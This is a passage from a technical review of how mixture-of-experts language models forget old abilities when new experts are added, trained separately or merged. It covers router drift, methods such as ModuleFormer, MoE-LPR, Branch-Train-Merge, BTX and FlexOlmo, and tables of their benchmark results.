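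*SAME* (2026) isolated the effect of the router in models that learn a series of tasks with images and text. It froze the experts for the first task and the vectors entering them, and let only the router keep changing. Accuracy fell by up to 2.1%, while the overlap between old and new routing fell only from 0.933 to 0.927. Either a few tokens matter a lot, or the overlap measure misses changes in the experts' shares.

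### ModuleFormer's penalty on new rows

Shen and colleagues foresaw this problem when they designed the procedure for adding modules to ModuleFormer. The router there has two steps. A matrix $B$ transforms the token's vector and a ReLU sets negative values to zero, then a matrix $A$ with one row per expert produces the scores. New experts, which start with random weights, need new rows, $A'$:

$$h'(x) = \begin{bmatrix} A \\ A' \end{bmatrix} \mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)$$

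Shen and colleagues freeze $A$ and $B$, so an old expert's score for a given vector never changes. They train only $A'$ and the new experts, and add a penalty called routing regularisation, $\lambda \lVert A' \rVert^2$, on the squared size of the new rows. The penalty keeps these rows small, which lowers the new experts' scores, so the router uses those experts less.

In the example, halving the new row to (0.375, 0.75) lowers its score on the English token to 0.75. Expert 2 returns to the top two, and the English output is exactly what it was. But the new expert's score on the Vietnamese token also halves, and its share there drops from 71% to 48%. The penalty shortens the row without changing its direction, so protecting English also reduces the new expert's contribution on Vietnamese.

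The penalty also pulls new experts' scores towards zero, which may still be higher than the old experts' scores. If the old experts all had negative scores on some token, a new expert with a score of zero would rank first. Winning scores are probably positive most of the time, but the method doesn't ensure it.

Shen and colleagues tested the procedure without replay by training on 6 billion tokens of purely Vietnamese text. The new modules had 151 million weights, enough for one attention head and one feed-forward expert in each of the model's 24 layers. The scores are again for mLAMA, the multiple-choice test of simple facts.

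| Model and training | English | Change | Vietnamese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, before training | 80.9 | | 58.4 | |
| New modules, whole router trained | 73.8 | −7.1 | 66.0 | +7.6 |
| New modules, old router frozen, no penalty | 74.5 | −6.4 | 68.0 | +9.6 |
| Same, penalty strength 0.25 | 76.0 | −4.9 | 64.8 | +6.4 |
| Same, penalty strength 0.5 | 76.3 | −4.6 | 64.5 | +6.1 |
| Same, penalty strength 1 | 78.7 | −2.2 | 63.0 | +4.6 |
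| Dense GPT-Neo, before training | 78.6 | | 58.9 | |
| Dense, LoRA with 133 million weights | 70.3 | −8.3 | 59.8 | +0.9 |
| Dense, same LoRA with weight decay | 69.9 | −8.7 | 57.8 | −1.1 |
| Dense, LoRA with 24 million weights | 69.3 | −9.3 | 57.5 | −1.4 |

Freezing the old part of the router saved only 0.7 points of English. Most of the loss came through the new rows and new experts, as in the worked example. In Lifelong-MoE, Chen and colleagues also freeze the old rows, and they start each new row as a copy of an old one because random starts trained poorly. A copied row gives the same score as the original on every token. In the example, a copy of expert 1's row would score 2.0 on English and push out expert 2 before any training.

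The penalty works, but at a price. Going from no penalty to full strength saved 4.2 points of English and cost 5.0 points of Vietnamese. Mixing in English text was a much better deal. In the runs where a fifth of the text was English, a penalty of 0.5 left English only 0.6 points down and Vietnamese 6.6 points up, which beats the full penalty without English on both counts. With English in the mix, that penalty also cost almost nothing, since Vietnamese gained 6.7 points without it. (The embeddings could change in those runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

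LoRA, which did very badly, was the only dense method that Shen and colleagues tried on Vietnamese alone. In the runs with mixed text, GPT-Neo learned far more Vietnamese when all its weights could change. It might well have lost more English that way too, as the dense model of Thérien and colleagues did without replay. The experiment therefore shows how the penalty affects a modular model, but very little about how a modular model compares with a dense one.

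### Retraining only the router

If routing is the problem, a cheap solution is to train the new experts first and correct the router afterwards. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-LPR*, did this with Qwen-1.5, a dense model with 1.8 billion weights. They turned it into an MoE by making five copies of the feed-forward network in every layer, with the original as expert 0. The router picks two experts per token. Training then had two stages:

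1. The new experts and the router trained on 24 billion tokens of Greek, Hungarian and Turkish, with a balancing penalty and no text in the original languages. All the original weights stayed frozen.
2. In a "review" stage, only the router trained, on a mix of old and new languages. The old text was 138 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, about 0.6% of the amount of new text in the first stage.

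In the review stage, Zhou and colleagues dropped the balancing penalty and added a loss that tells the router where old text belongs:

$$L_{LPR} = -\sum_{t \in \text{old}} \log G_0(t)$$

$G_0(t)$ is the probability the router assigns expert 0 for token $t$. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls, so it trains the router to rank the original expert first on old languages.

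The table gives averages over five tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, reading and translation. The original model handled French and Portuguese fairly well, but neither language appeared in either stage.

| Model | English, Chinese, Spanish | Greek, Hungarian, Turkish | French, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 53.97 | 34.36 | 46.35 |
| Dense, all weights trained | 49.73 | 41.12 | 42.46 |
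| MoE, all weights trained | 50.44 | 42.25 | |
| MoE-LPR without the review | 47.14 | 45.04 | |
| MoE-LPR, review without the routing loss | 51.32 | 45.13 | 44.22 |
| MoE-LPR, both stages | 52.12 | 45.07 | 45.25 |

Without the review, the model lost 6.8 points on its original languages even though all its original weights were intact, which clearly contradicts the third premise. The dense model lost less, 4.2 points, when all its weights changed, though its training mix included the 138 million old tokens.

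The review then recovered 5.0 of the 6.8 points by changing only the router, without hurting performance on the new languages. Routing drift, rather than lost knowledge, must have caused the loss of those five points, because the review didn't change any expert.

The remaining 1.9-point loss may come from the router always picking two experts. Zhou and colleagues write that sending old text to expert 0 would make the model work exactly as it did before, but in their design expert 0 never works alone. If it gets a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up gets 0.1, the runner-up still supplies 11% of the layer's output. The largest remaining loss was in reading comprehension, which fell from 56.5 to 51.8. A router that could choose the original expert alone might recover more, but different tokens would then use different numbers of experts.

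The comparison with the dense model is fairer than most, because the dense model got the same old text and the researchers reported the better of two learning rates for it. However, they didn't try it with more replay, which is the obvious remedy for a dense model. MoE-LPR also stores 5.8 billion weights and uses 2.6 billion per token, compared with 1.8 billion for the dense model. MoE-LPR's main advantage is how little old text it needs. Li and colleagues had to use about five times as much old text as new text before a dense Qwen model almost stopped forgetting, though that is a stricter standard than MoE-LPR meets.

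The old text also did not have to come from Qwen's own pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues took theirs from public collections. Marek and colleagues found that such substitute text can backfire in ordinary replay because the model starts learning it. A router has so few weights that the substitute text can do much less damage.

French and Portuguese lost 1.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the dense model, so the router learned something that applies beyond the three languages in the review. Both languages are close to Spanish, though, and Japanese or Arabic would have been a harder test. The two stages seem to matter for this generalization. When Zhou and colleagues moved the old text and the routing loss into the first stage, the score on the three reviewed languages was nearly as good (51.90), but the score on French and Portuguese fell to 43.71.

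### A larger model, without old text

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, applied a similar design, DeltaMoE, to a model with 7.6 billion weights. It has one frozen expert and three new ones, and they trained it on 9 billion tokens of Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali. To get a model that follows instructions without instruction training, they subtracted the weights of Qwen's base model from those of its public instruction-tuned model and added the difference to their own model, including every expert.

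The main comparison used no old text, but the router still sent nearly all English tokens to the frozen expert. It sent Hungarian tokens to the new experts in the upper layers and to the frozen one in the middle layers. So drift isn't inevitable when the router is trained only on new text. Zhou and colleagues' smaller model was trained on more than twice as much new text, which may partly explain why it drifted so badly. This is a guess, because nobody has varied the amount of new text and the size of the model separately.

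| Model | Original languages | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Public instruction-tuned model | 82.33 | 59.83 |
| Dense, weights averaged with the public model | 81.36 | 70.09 |
| Dense, instruction-tuning difference added | 79.22 | 71.73 |
| Dense, difference added, twice the new text | 77.92 | 73.03 |
| DeltaMoE | 81.17 | 74.97 |

On the original languages, DeltaMoE did no better than a dense model whose weights were averaged with those of the public model. Averaging moves every weight halfway back to where it started, which undoes part of the forgetting and part of the learning. DeltaMoE scored 4.9 points higher on the new languages, so it learned more for the same amount of forgetting. It also uses 13.3 billion weights per token instead of 7.6 billion. Training the averaged dense model on twice as much new text, to match DeltaMoE's training compute, didn't close the gap (81.38 and 69.14).

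### Controlling which tokens train the new experts

Old text is not always available, so some researchers have tried to prevent drift using only the new data. In *On Token's Dilemma*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions about images on eight tasks in a row. They added 16 small low-rank experts for each task and froze the old experts and their router weights. The model still had a BWT of −16.7 points, compared with −23.1 for a single LoRA trained on all eight tasks, so freezing the old parts removed only about a quarter of the forgetting.

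To find out where the drift came from, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment with two tasks. They sorted the tokens in the second task's data by comparing the best score among the old experts with the best score among the new ones. Then they restricted which tokens could train the new parts:

- Training only on tokens that clearly favoured the new experts gave strong results on the new task with little forgetting.
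- Leaving out tokens that clearly favoured the old experts changed little either way.
- Training only on ambiguous tokens, with similar scores for both groups, neither taught the new task nor preserved the old one.

In the worked example, a Vietnamese article contains numbers, names and punctuation that look much the same in English. Each training step on one of these moves the router's new row towards vectors that also occur in English text, and the new expert learns little from that step.

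Their remedy measures how close the two best scores are:

$$D = \frac{|c_{new} - c_{old}|}{\max(|c_{new}|, |c_{old}|)}$$

A token can train the new experts only if the best new score, $c_{new}$, is larger than the best old score and $D$ is above 20%. If the best old score is 2.0 and the best new score is 2.2, $D$ is 9%, so the token goes to the old experts. If the best new score is 3.0 instead, $D$ is 33% and the token goes to the new experts. The rule applies only during training.

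The rule, combined with a balancing penalty and two smaller penalties that keep the groups apart, improved BWT from −16.7 to −4.7 and average final accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0%. Adding a small store of old examples brought BWT to −1.6. These figures cover only the eight tasks, so they don't measure whether the model kept its general abilities. Zhao and colleagues calculate BWT by dividing by the number of tasks, eight, while the usual definition, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, divides by seven. On that definition, the first two BWT figures would be about −19.1 and −5.3.

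*CoPre-MoE* (2026), another design for image-and-text models, reduces the number of routing decisions by choosing the experts for a whole answer from one vector, which it takes from an early frozen layer just before the model starts to answer. An old question always produces the same vector, however many experts the model has gained since. The old experts and their routing weights stay frozen, and the new routing weights train under an orthogonality constraint meant to prevent collisions with the old ones. In the worked example, this constraint would turn the new row away from the English direction instead of shortening it.

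*LEGO*, a method for MoE language models from ICML 2026, takes the opposite approach to ModuleFormer's penalty. It adds experts and applies "routing pressure" that steers new-domain tokens towards them. A second term keeps the existing experts close to their weights in the previous checkpoint. The abstract reports a consistently better trade-off between new and old abilities but gives no figures.

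Pushing new text towards new experts helps protect the old ones, because text that goes to a new expert doesn't change an old one. But raising the new expert's score on Vietnamese can also raise its score on English. In the example, doubling the new expert's row would raise its English score from 1.5 to 3.0, above the scores of both old experts. The router therefore also needs a way to separate the two kinds of text. Holding the old experts' weights near a checkpoint doesn't provide one, because the router can still send their text to the new expert.

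### Computing the router instead of training it

A router can also avoid the problem if it doesn't learn by gradient steps. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines several dense models into an MoE and calculates the router by ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear function. If the rows of $X$ are token vectors and $Y$ records which expert should process each token, the solution is

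$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ are sums over tokens, so a new domain's tokens can be added to them without keeping the old text. For fixed token vectors, the result is the same as if all the data had arrived together. In the worked example, fitting 1 on the Vietnamese token and 0 on the English one gives the new expert a row of about (−0.67, 1.33), which points the same way as (−1, 2).

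However, the vectors aren't fixed in a deep model. From the second MoE layer onwards, a token's vector depends on which experts processed it earlier, so each domain's data effectively pass through a different model. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the effect is negligible because the attention layers are the same for every domain. That may be right for similar English domains, but it seems less safe to assume for a new language, where the vectors could differ a great deal depending on which experts processed the token.

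### Calling on new experts only when the model is unsure

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, remove the learned router. They train a small low-rank expert for each passage and store these experts outside the model. At each step, the system computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. When the entropy is above 2.0, the system runs a keyword search with the text so far and adds the experts for the three best-matching passages to the model's last feed-forward layer. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.0 is about as much uncertainty as a choice between seven equally likely tokens.

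In theory, this is a good way to address routing drift. When the model is confident, it never calls an expert, so its output doesn't change. Adding a passage to the search index barely affects how the system scores the others. And because the experts act only in the last layer, they can't change the vectors that earlier layers compute.

Uncertainty is a poor sign that text belongs to a new domain. A story in plain English has many positions where dozens of words would fit, and at each one the system would bring in the experts for whichever passages share the most words with the story. Those experts stay active until the next uncertain token, so they also affect the confident predictions in between. The model also gets one round of fine-tuning on answer formats before the experts are added, which could itself cause some forgetting.

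The main experiments measure only how well the system answers questions that need outside knowledge. With a 1-billion-weight Llama model, it matched the exact answer on 18.0% of questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, compared with 7.7% for one LoRA trained on all the passages. These results are evidence about learning, but they don't show whether the method protects old abilities. Running general benchmarks with the experts available would be enough to test that.

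### Labels, old text or a checkpoint

Every remedy needs some information about which text is old, and they differ in where it comes from.

| Method | Needed in training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| DEMix | The source of every document | The source, or a text sample to estimate it |
| ModuleFormer's penalty | New text only | Nothing extra |
| MoE-LPR | A little old text, labelled as old | Nothing extra |
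| Token rule of Zhao and colleagues | New text, and the point where a new task starts | Nothing extra |
| *LEGO* | New text and the previous checkpoint | Nothing extra |
| Ridge-regression router | Text sorted by domain, or stored sums | Nothing extra |
| Decoupled experts | Passages to train on | A search index and the stored experts |

Labels are the strongest protection where they exist, as they do for medical images. They are much less useful for a chatbot, because one conversation can move from law to code to Vietnamese, and someone would have to label each part.

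A checkpoint of the old model is easy to keep, but it doesn't by itself give the router any information about old text. Designs that freeze the whole old model can restore it by switching off the new experts, but knowing when to do so is difficult.

Using old text is the most direct answer to that question, and it worked well for both ModuleFormer and MoE-LPR. MoE-LPR used 138 million tokens, few enough that the original model could plausibly generate them, as Marek and colleagues had Llama do for replay. This would remove the need for old data when the developers never released it.

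## Training experts apart and merging them

In the designs covered so far that add experts beside frozen ones, a single developer holds the model and trains every addition. Several groups could instead each train a copy of one pretrained model on their own data and combine the copies afterwards. One group's training then can't overwrite what another group's copy has learned. But each copy still forgets, as the seven dense copies in the FlexOlmo study did, so the merged model needs another source for the lost abilities.

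### Why copies drift apart

Two very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, but their average may not. For example, a tiny network that computes $y = v\,u\,x$ from two weights, $u$ and $v$, gives $4x$ at both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but the average of those settings, (0, 0), gives zero for every input. Averaging works while the copies stay near their shared starting weights. If two copies start at (2, 2) and training moves them slightly, to (2.2, 2) and (2, 2.2), each gives $4.4x$ and their average gives $4.41x$.

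In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast in language models. They trained eight models on eight domains and averaged the weights. When the models shared only their random starting weights, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands. It became usable when all eight started from one partly trained model, and it worked best when this shared training made up about 60% to 70% of the total.

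*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) also attributes failed merges to experts drifting into incompatible regions of weight space. It proposes training each copy on a mixture of all the objectives, weighted towards its own. This works much like replay, but it isn't an option for groups that can't share data.

### Averaging the weights

Write $\theta_0$ for the ancestor's weights and $\Delta_i$ for the change that training made to copy $i$. The average of $n$ copies is

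$$\theta_{avg} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

Averaging $n$ copies shrinks each copy's changes to $1/n$ of their size, so with more copies, less of each one's learning and forgetting remains. In a four-domain test by Shi and colleagues, the copy trained on maths scored 50.4 on maths and the average of the models scored 17.5. On GEN5, a group of five question-answering tests in which the model writes its own answers, the public model scored 58.8, the maths copy 46.3 and the average 53.8.

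Averaging can also produce a model worse than the original. In *Nexus*, Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of a 2.8-billion-parameter model with those of specialised copies of it. The original scored 27.1 on knowledge tests, and the averaged model scored 17.6.

Giving the copies unequal shares helps. Li, Gururangan and colleagues set each copy's share to the probability that the target text came from its domain, which they estimated from a sample of the text using Bayes' rule, as in DEMix. The table gives average perplexity on the eight training domains for models trained with the same number of updates.

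| Method | 125 million weights per copy | 1.3 billion weights per copy |
|---|---|---|
| One dense model, all domains | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| DEMix | 18.2 | 13.7 |
| Weights averaged, equal shares | 47.4 | 18.0 |
| Weights averaged, shares fitted to the domain | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| Predictions averaged | 17.2 | 13.0 |

The fitted average produces a different model for each domain, using a sample from that domain. Only the equally weighted average gives one model for all eight domains, and it did worse than the dense model at every size.

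### Averaging the predictions

The last row of the table is Branch-Train-Merge (BTM) itself, which keeps the copies whole. Each copy predicts the next token, and the system averages their probabilities, again with shares from Bayes' rule. Specialisation matters, since eight copies trained on random slices of the same data had a perplexity of 17.4 at the larger size, worse than the single dense model.

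This design can limit forgetting. If the original model stays in the set and has weight $w$ on some old text, the combined probability of each correct token is at least $w$ times the probability that the original model gave it. Perplexity on that text can therefore rise by at most a factor of $1/w$. With a weight of 0.9, the rise is at most 11%, however bad the other copies are. A router inside the network gives no such limit, because a small disturbance in one layer can grow in the next.

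The limit is useless if the original model's share is close to zero. *Branch-Train-MiX* tested BTM with Llama-2 7B and three specialised copies, choosing the two models whose training data best matched the prompt's distinctive words. The general-knowledge score on TriviaQA fell from 58.5 to 38.5 even though the original Llama was one of the four candidates, so the selection must often have left it out. Shi and colleagues chose models by how well each one predicted the prompt, and their BTM merge of the public model's specialised copies scored 57.7 on GEN5, close to the public model's 58.8.

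Full BTM runs every copy for every token at inference, which meant eight copies in the experiment above. Running only the best two still takes twice the computation of a single model.

### Branch-Train-MiX

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) combines separately trained copies of a model into a single sparse model. Its developers at Meta continued training three copies of Llama-2 7B, one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer of the merged model has four experts, the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original Llama, and a new router picks two for each token. BTX averages the four models' remaining weights, including attention and embeddings, on the assumption that these parts specialise less. The whole model then trains for another 80 billion tokens on data from all the sources.

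The table compares BTX with the models it was built from and with alternatives. GSM8K tests school maths and HumanEval tests coding. The dense model trained on the same data as BTX, first the domain data and then the final mixture. The "identical experts" model started with four copies of Llama's feed-forward networks and trained only on the final mixture, for about the same computing time as BTX.

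| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58.5 | 46.1 | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| Maths copy | 37.1 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 25.0 |
| Code copy | 29.9 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 31.7 |
| Wikipedia copy | 57.2 | 43.1 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| BTM, two models | 38.5 | 44.3 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Dense, same data | 55.3 | 49.8 | 26.7 | 20.7 |
| Identical experts, mixed data | 58.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 26.2 |
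| BTX | 57.1 | 52.5 | 37.1 | 28.7 |

BTX kept almost all of Llama's general knowledge and most of what the maths and code copies had learned. The dense model lost a little more on TriviaQA and learned much less maths and code, but BTX also uses more weights per token, 11 billion against 7 billion.

The model with identical experts kept as much of its old abilities as BTX did. None of its experts had specialised beforehand, but a fifth of its training text came from Llama's pretraining data. Separate training therefore doesn't explain why the old abilities survived here. Separate training is faster because the copies train in parallel without communicating, and BTX processed twice as many tokens in the same computing time.

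### How much old data the joint stage needs

About 19% of the text in BTX's joint stage, or roughly 15 billion tokens, was original Llama-2 pretraining data. That is under 1% of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama-2, and less than a third of what the model with identical experts replayed. Meta has not released this data, so an outside developer would have to find a substitute. The paper reports no run without the replayed data.

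The old data may be needed mainly for the parts that didn't exist before the merge. In a shorter experiment with 10 billion tokens and no balancing penalty, freezing all four experts during the joint stage left the average score on five tests practically unchanged (34.7 against 34.6). The joint stage mostly trained the router and repaired the averaged layers.

Joint training can't repair them for a domain missing from its training data. Shi and colleagues ran BTX with only public web text in the joint stage. The merged model kept its general abilities, scoring 56.2 on MMLU against the public model's 57.0, but it scored only 16.8 on maths, compared with 50.4 for the maths copy alone.

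Nexus shows the same thing happening to an old ability. Gritsch and colleagues built a merged model much as in BTX, except that the original model's feed-forward network runs on every token and the router adds one specialised expert. When they deliberately left code out of the joint training, the average on general tests rose from 47.1 to 50.6, but the coding score fell from 8.4 to 2.7, even though the old feed-forward weights were always in use. Joint training has to include some data for every ability that the merged model should keep, old or new.

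### Adding an expert after the merge

Gritsch and colleagues left out the code expert at first so that they could add it later. An ordinary router has to learn a new row from scratch for each new expert. Nexus instead uses a small network, trained during the merge, to compute the row from an embedding of the expert's training data. The embedding is a vector that summarises the documents, so a new expert starts with a sensible row.

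They trained a separate copy of the original model on code and added its feed-forward networks as an expert. They also blended a small share of its attention and other shared weights into the merged model, keeping the share small to avoid disturbing the existing experts. Then they fine-tuned the result on up to a billion tokens, half code and half old data.

The coding score returned to about the original model's 8.4, short of the 14.3 that the code copy reached alone. General scores fell by 1.9%, or about one point, while the code copy scored 42.1 on those tests. This loss is small, but the shared layers did change, and half of the fine-tuning text was replay.

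### FlexOlmo's frozen anchor

BTX and Nexus both need one place where data from every domain comes together, which FlexOlmo avoids. Starting from a public model, each data owner does the following:

1. The owner builds a version of the public model with two experts in each layer, both copies of the public feed-forward network.
2. One copy stays frozen as the anchor, together with its router row, the attention layers and all the other shared parts.
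3. The other copy and its router row train on the owner's private data, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments.

Merging then only requires collecting the new experts in one model and stacking their router rows. No weights need averaging, because the shared layers never changed and every expert was trained alongside the same anchor.

The router is the weak point because it has never been trained on the domains together. For each new row, Shi and colleagues use another language model to embed 1,000 documents from the owner's data, then initialize the row to the average embedding. When they initialized the rows randomly instead, the trained rows were very similar to one another, which made merging harder.

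They also add a negative bias to every new expert's score. During training, the router compares each new expert only with the public one, and many different rows can win that comparison on medical text, say, while also winning on a lot of text that isn't medical. After merging, the mistakes add up. If each of seven new experts wrongly outscores the public expert on 5% of general text, and the mistakes are independent, at least one does so on 30% of it. With a bias $b_i$, expert $i$ outscores the public expert only when

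$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{pub} \cdot x$$

If a general token gives the public expert a score of 1.0 and the medical expert 1.2, a bias of −0.5 lowers the medical expert's score to 0.7. The bias also applies during training, so each new expert trains on a narrower selection of text, closer to the core of its domain.

The final model runs four of its eight experts for each token. Only one of the eight is public, so at least three domain experts contribute even to plain web text, and old text never goes through exactly the same computation as before. The rule given earlier for one new expert applies to each of them, so the disturbance to old text depends on how large their shares are and how far each has moved from the anchor. FlexOlmo limits both but brings neither to zero.

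An optional last step tunes only the merged model's router, using public data. Each owner trains a small classifier to find public documents that resemble their private ones. The router then trains on these documents and on general public text, 5 billion tokens in all.

### What the merged model kept

Shi and colleagues merged the public model with experts for seven domains. The table compares the merged model with the public model and with BTM, the best earlier merging method in their tests. MC9 is a group of nine multiple-choice tests, AGIEval uses questions from admission exams, and SciRIFF tests understanding of scientific papers.

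| Test | Public model | BTM, two models | FlexOlmo, no router tuning | FlexOlmo, router tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC9 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| GEN5 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 26.2 | 28.3 | 34.0 | 30.9 |
| AGIEval | 39.9 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| BBH | 35.7 | 44.3 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
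| Poetry | 47.8 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| SciRIFF | 48.1 | 46.3 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| Code | 1.1 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Average | 42.4 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

With router tuning, the merged model beat the public model on every test, and none of the seven dense copies came close to doing so. Its average score was 24% higher than the public model's, although the paper's abstract reports a 41% improvement. About half of the gain came from mathematics and code, where the public model could do almost nothing.

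MMLU is a poor test of retention here, despite the rise from 55.9 to 60.4. Shi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the Reddit posts as academic multiple-choice questions, and they picked the forums by searching with queries adapted from MMLU's test questions. One of the seven experts was therefore trained on data very like MMLU, which probably also explains why the dense copy trained on Reddit kept its MMLU score while losing so much else.

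GEN5 is more informative, because every dense copy got worse at it. Without router tuning, the merged model also lost 5.6 points, so merging brought back some forgetting. Tuning only the router recovered all 5.6 points, so the loss came from routing drift and not lost knowledge, as in MoE-LPR. The 5 billion tokens of public data are about 1.4% of what the seven experts trained on. Tuning lowered the model's scores by 3.6 points in mathematics and 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, though both stayed well above the public model's.

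### What each component contributes

In the smaller test with three new experts (mathematics, educational text and code), Shi and colleagues removed one more component of the method for each row below, although they don't state outright that the last row is cumulative. None of these models had router tuning.

| Version | GEN5 | MMLU | Mathematics | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 58.8 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 36.9 |
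| Full method | 58.6 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| No bias | 55.6 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Also no domain embeddings | 55.4 | 56.1 | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| Also no training beside the anchor | 51.5 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 38.8 |

Training beside the anchor matters most. Without it, the average falls to 38.8, barely above the public model's, and the merged model loses most of its mathematical ability. MMLU hardly changes, so the anchor seems to help the model use new skills more than keep old ones.

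Removing the bias, by contrast, lowers the score by only 0.9 points on average but by 3.0 on GEN5, the test on which the larger model later had trouble. These figures come from 100 questions per subtask, so the three-point gap could be partly noise, but it is plausible because a rule that favours the public expert should protect old abilities.

Before any router tuning, the full method lost 0.2 points on GEN5 with three new experts and 5.6 with seven. This fits the idea that each added expert gives the router another chance to make a mistake. If so, the problem would get worse as more owners joined. Shi and colleagues didn't test more than seven new experts, and the four extra experts are also a different kind from the first three.

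### Taking an expert out again

Because each owner's data affects only that owner's expert and router row, anyone can withdraw the data by deleting both. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, results on news writing got worse and results on the other tests stayed about the same. Deletion removes the data's influence most completely in the version without router tuning, because tuning adjusts all the router rows together while the news expert is present.

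BTM also allows a domain to be removed by deleting its copy, but the removal is complete only if the shared starting model didn't train on that domain. Deleting a domain's copy raised average perplexity on that domain from 17.2 to 26.6 when the starting model had trained on all eight domains. Perplexity rose more, from 19.2 to 32.8, when the starting model had trained only on JavaScript code. In BTX, joint training spreads every domain's influence across the whole model, so removing an expert doesn't remove the influence of its data.

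Removing an expert can also reveal that it was harming the merged model. In *DistMoE*, Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026) merged five experts for answering questions about images, each trained on a different dataset. Removing the expert trained on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs, raised the merged model's score on TextVQA itself from 42.7 to 45.2.

### FlexOlmo in later tests

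Three groups published work that builds on FlexOlmo in 2026, and they disagree about how well the method works. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the experts need to be so large. They took the six publicly available experts, subtracted the public expert's weights from each, and kept only a low-rank approximation of the difference. The merged model shrank from 33.3 billion weights to 10.8 billion, and its average on six groups of general tests rose from 45.46 to 47.18. Discarding part of what the experts had learned seems to have done no harm overall, though tests of reasoning needed higher ranks than tests of knowledge. Pirchert and colleagues chose the best rank for each expert on the same tests they report, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

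In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) compared FlexOlmo's method with simpler merges. They fine-tuned Llama-3 models on three sets of common-sense questions and merged the resulting models.

| Method | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Weights averaged | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| BTM | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| FlexOlmo's method | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| MetaMoE | 74.4 | 81.6 |

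Plain averaging beat FlexOlmo's method at both sizes. But the three tasks are very similar, and with the larger model, each fine-tuned copy improved even on the two tasks it hadn't trained on, so there was little conflict for a merge to resolve. FlexOlmo's own tests combined domains as different as poetry and code, after far longer training, and averaging did badly. Plain averaging therefore seems good enough when the copies' weights have changed only a little, and in similar directions.

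Jiang and colleagues also criticise the public documents that FlexOlmo uses for router tuning, because choosing them only by similarity to the private data gives many near-duplicates. Choosing them for variety as well raised the score of FlexOlmo's method with the larger model from 77.5 to 79.8. Their own method also trains the experts on these documents, both before and after merging, which improves coordination but gives up the clean separation that lets an owner withdraw.

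Singha and colleagues' experiments with images give the clearest sign of forgetting. They found that experts trained beside the anchor still drift from it by different amounts, so an expert with large deviations can dominate the output whatever its share. DistMoE adds a second stage where each owner trains a small linear adapter on the expert's output and adjusts the router, using private data plus a little public data. The table gives results for a model with 2.7 billion weights. GQA is one of the five datasets the experts trained on. The others test science questions, whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture (POPE), and open-ended questions about images.

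| Model | GQA | ScienceQA | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 32.8 | 69.3 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| FlexOlmo's method | 54.8 | 62.8 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| DistMoE | 56.5 | 66.3 | 80.5 | 55.9 | 19.8 |
| Joint training on pooled data | 56.7 | 68.4 | 85.7 | 76.2 | 20.2 |

FlexOlmo's method learned the new task well, but its scores fell on all four of the others, including by 21 points on LLaVA-Bench. DistMoE recovered part of the losses. Joint training on the pooled data preserved the LLaVA-Bench score, so the new data alone don't explain the drop there. However, the version of FlexOlmo in this comparison had no router tuning and apparently no negative bias, the two parts of the method that did most to protect old abilities in the original experiments.

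## Forgetting when experts go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

FlexOlmo's experts learned from raw text while the shared attention layers and embeddings stayed frozen. An assistant also needs supervised fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues tried keeping the shared layers frozen through these stages too, so that training one expert would not affect the others, but the experts learned badly or not at all. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), therefore unfreezes the shared layers step by step.

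### How BAR works

Morrison and colleagues started with a dense model of 7 billion weights that had already gone through fine-tuning for chat and reinforcement learning for following precise instructions. They wanted to improve it in four domains: maths, code, tool use (writing function calls that a program can run) and safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones). BAR has three stages:

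1. Each domain gets its own two-expert model. One expert is a frozen anchor, a copy of the finished starting model's feed-forward weights. The other expert trains on the domain, beginning from the weights the model had before its instruction tuning.
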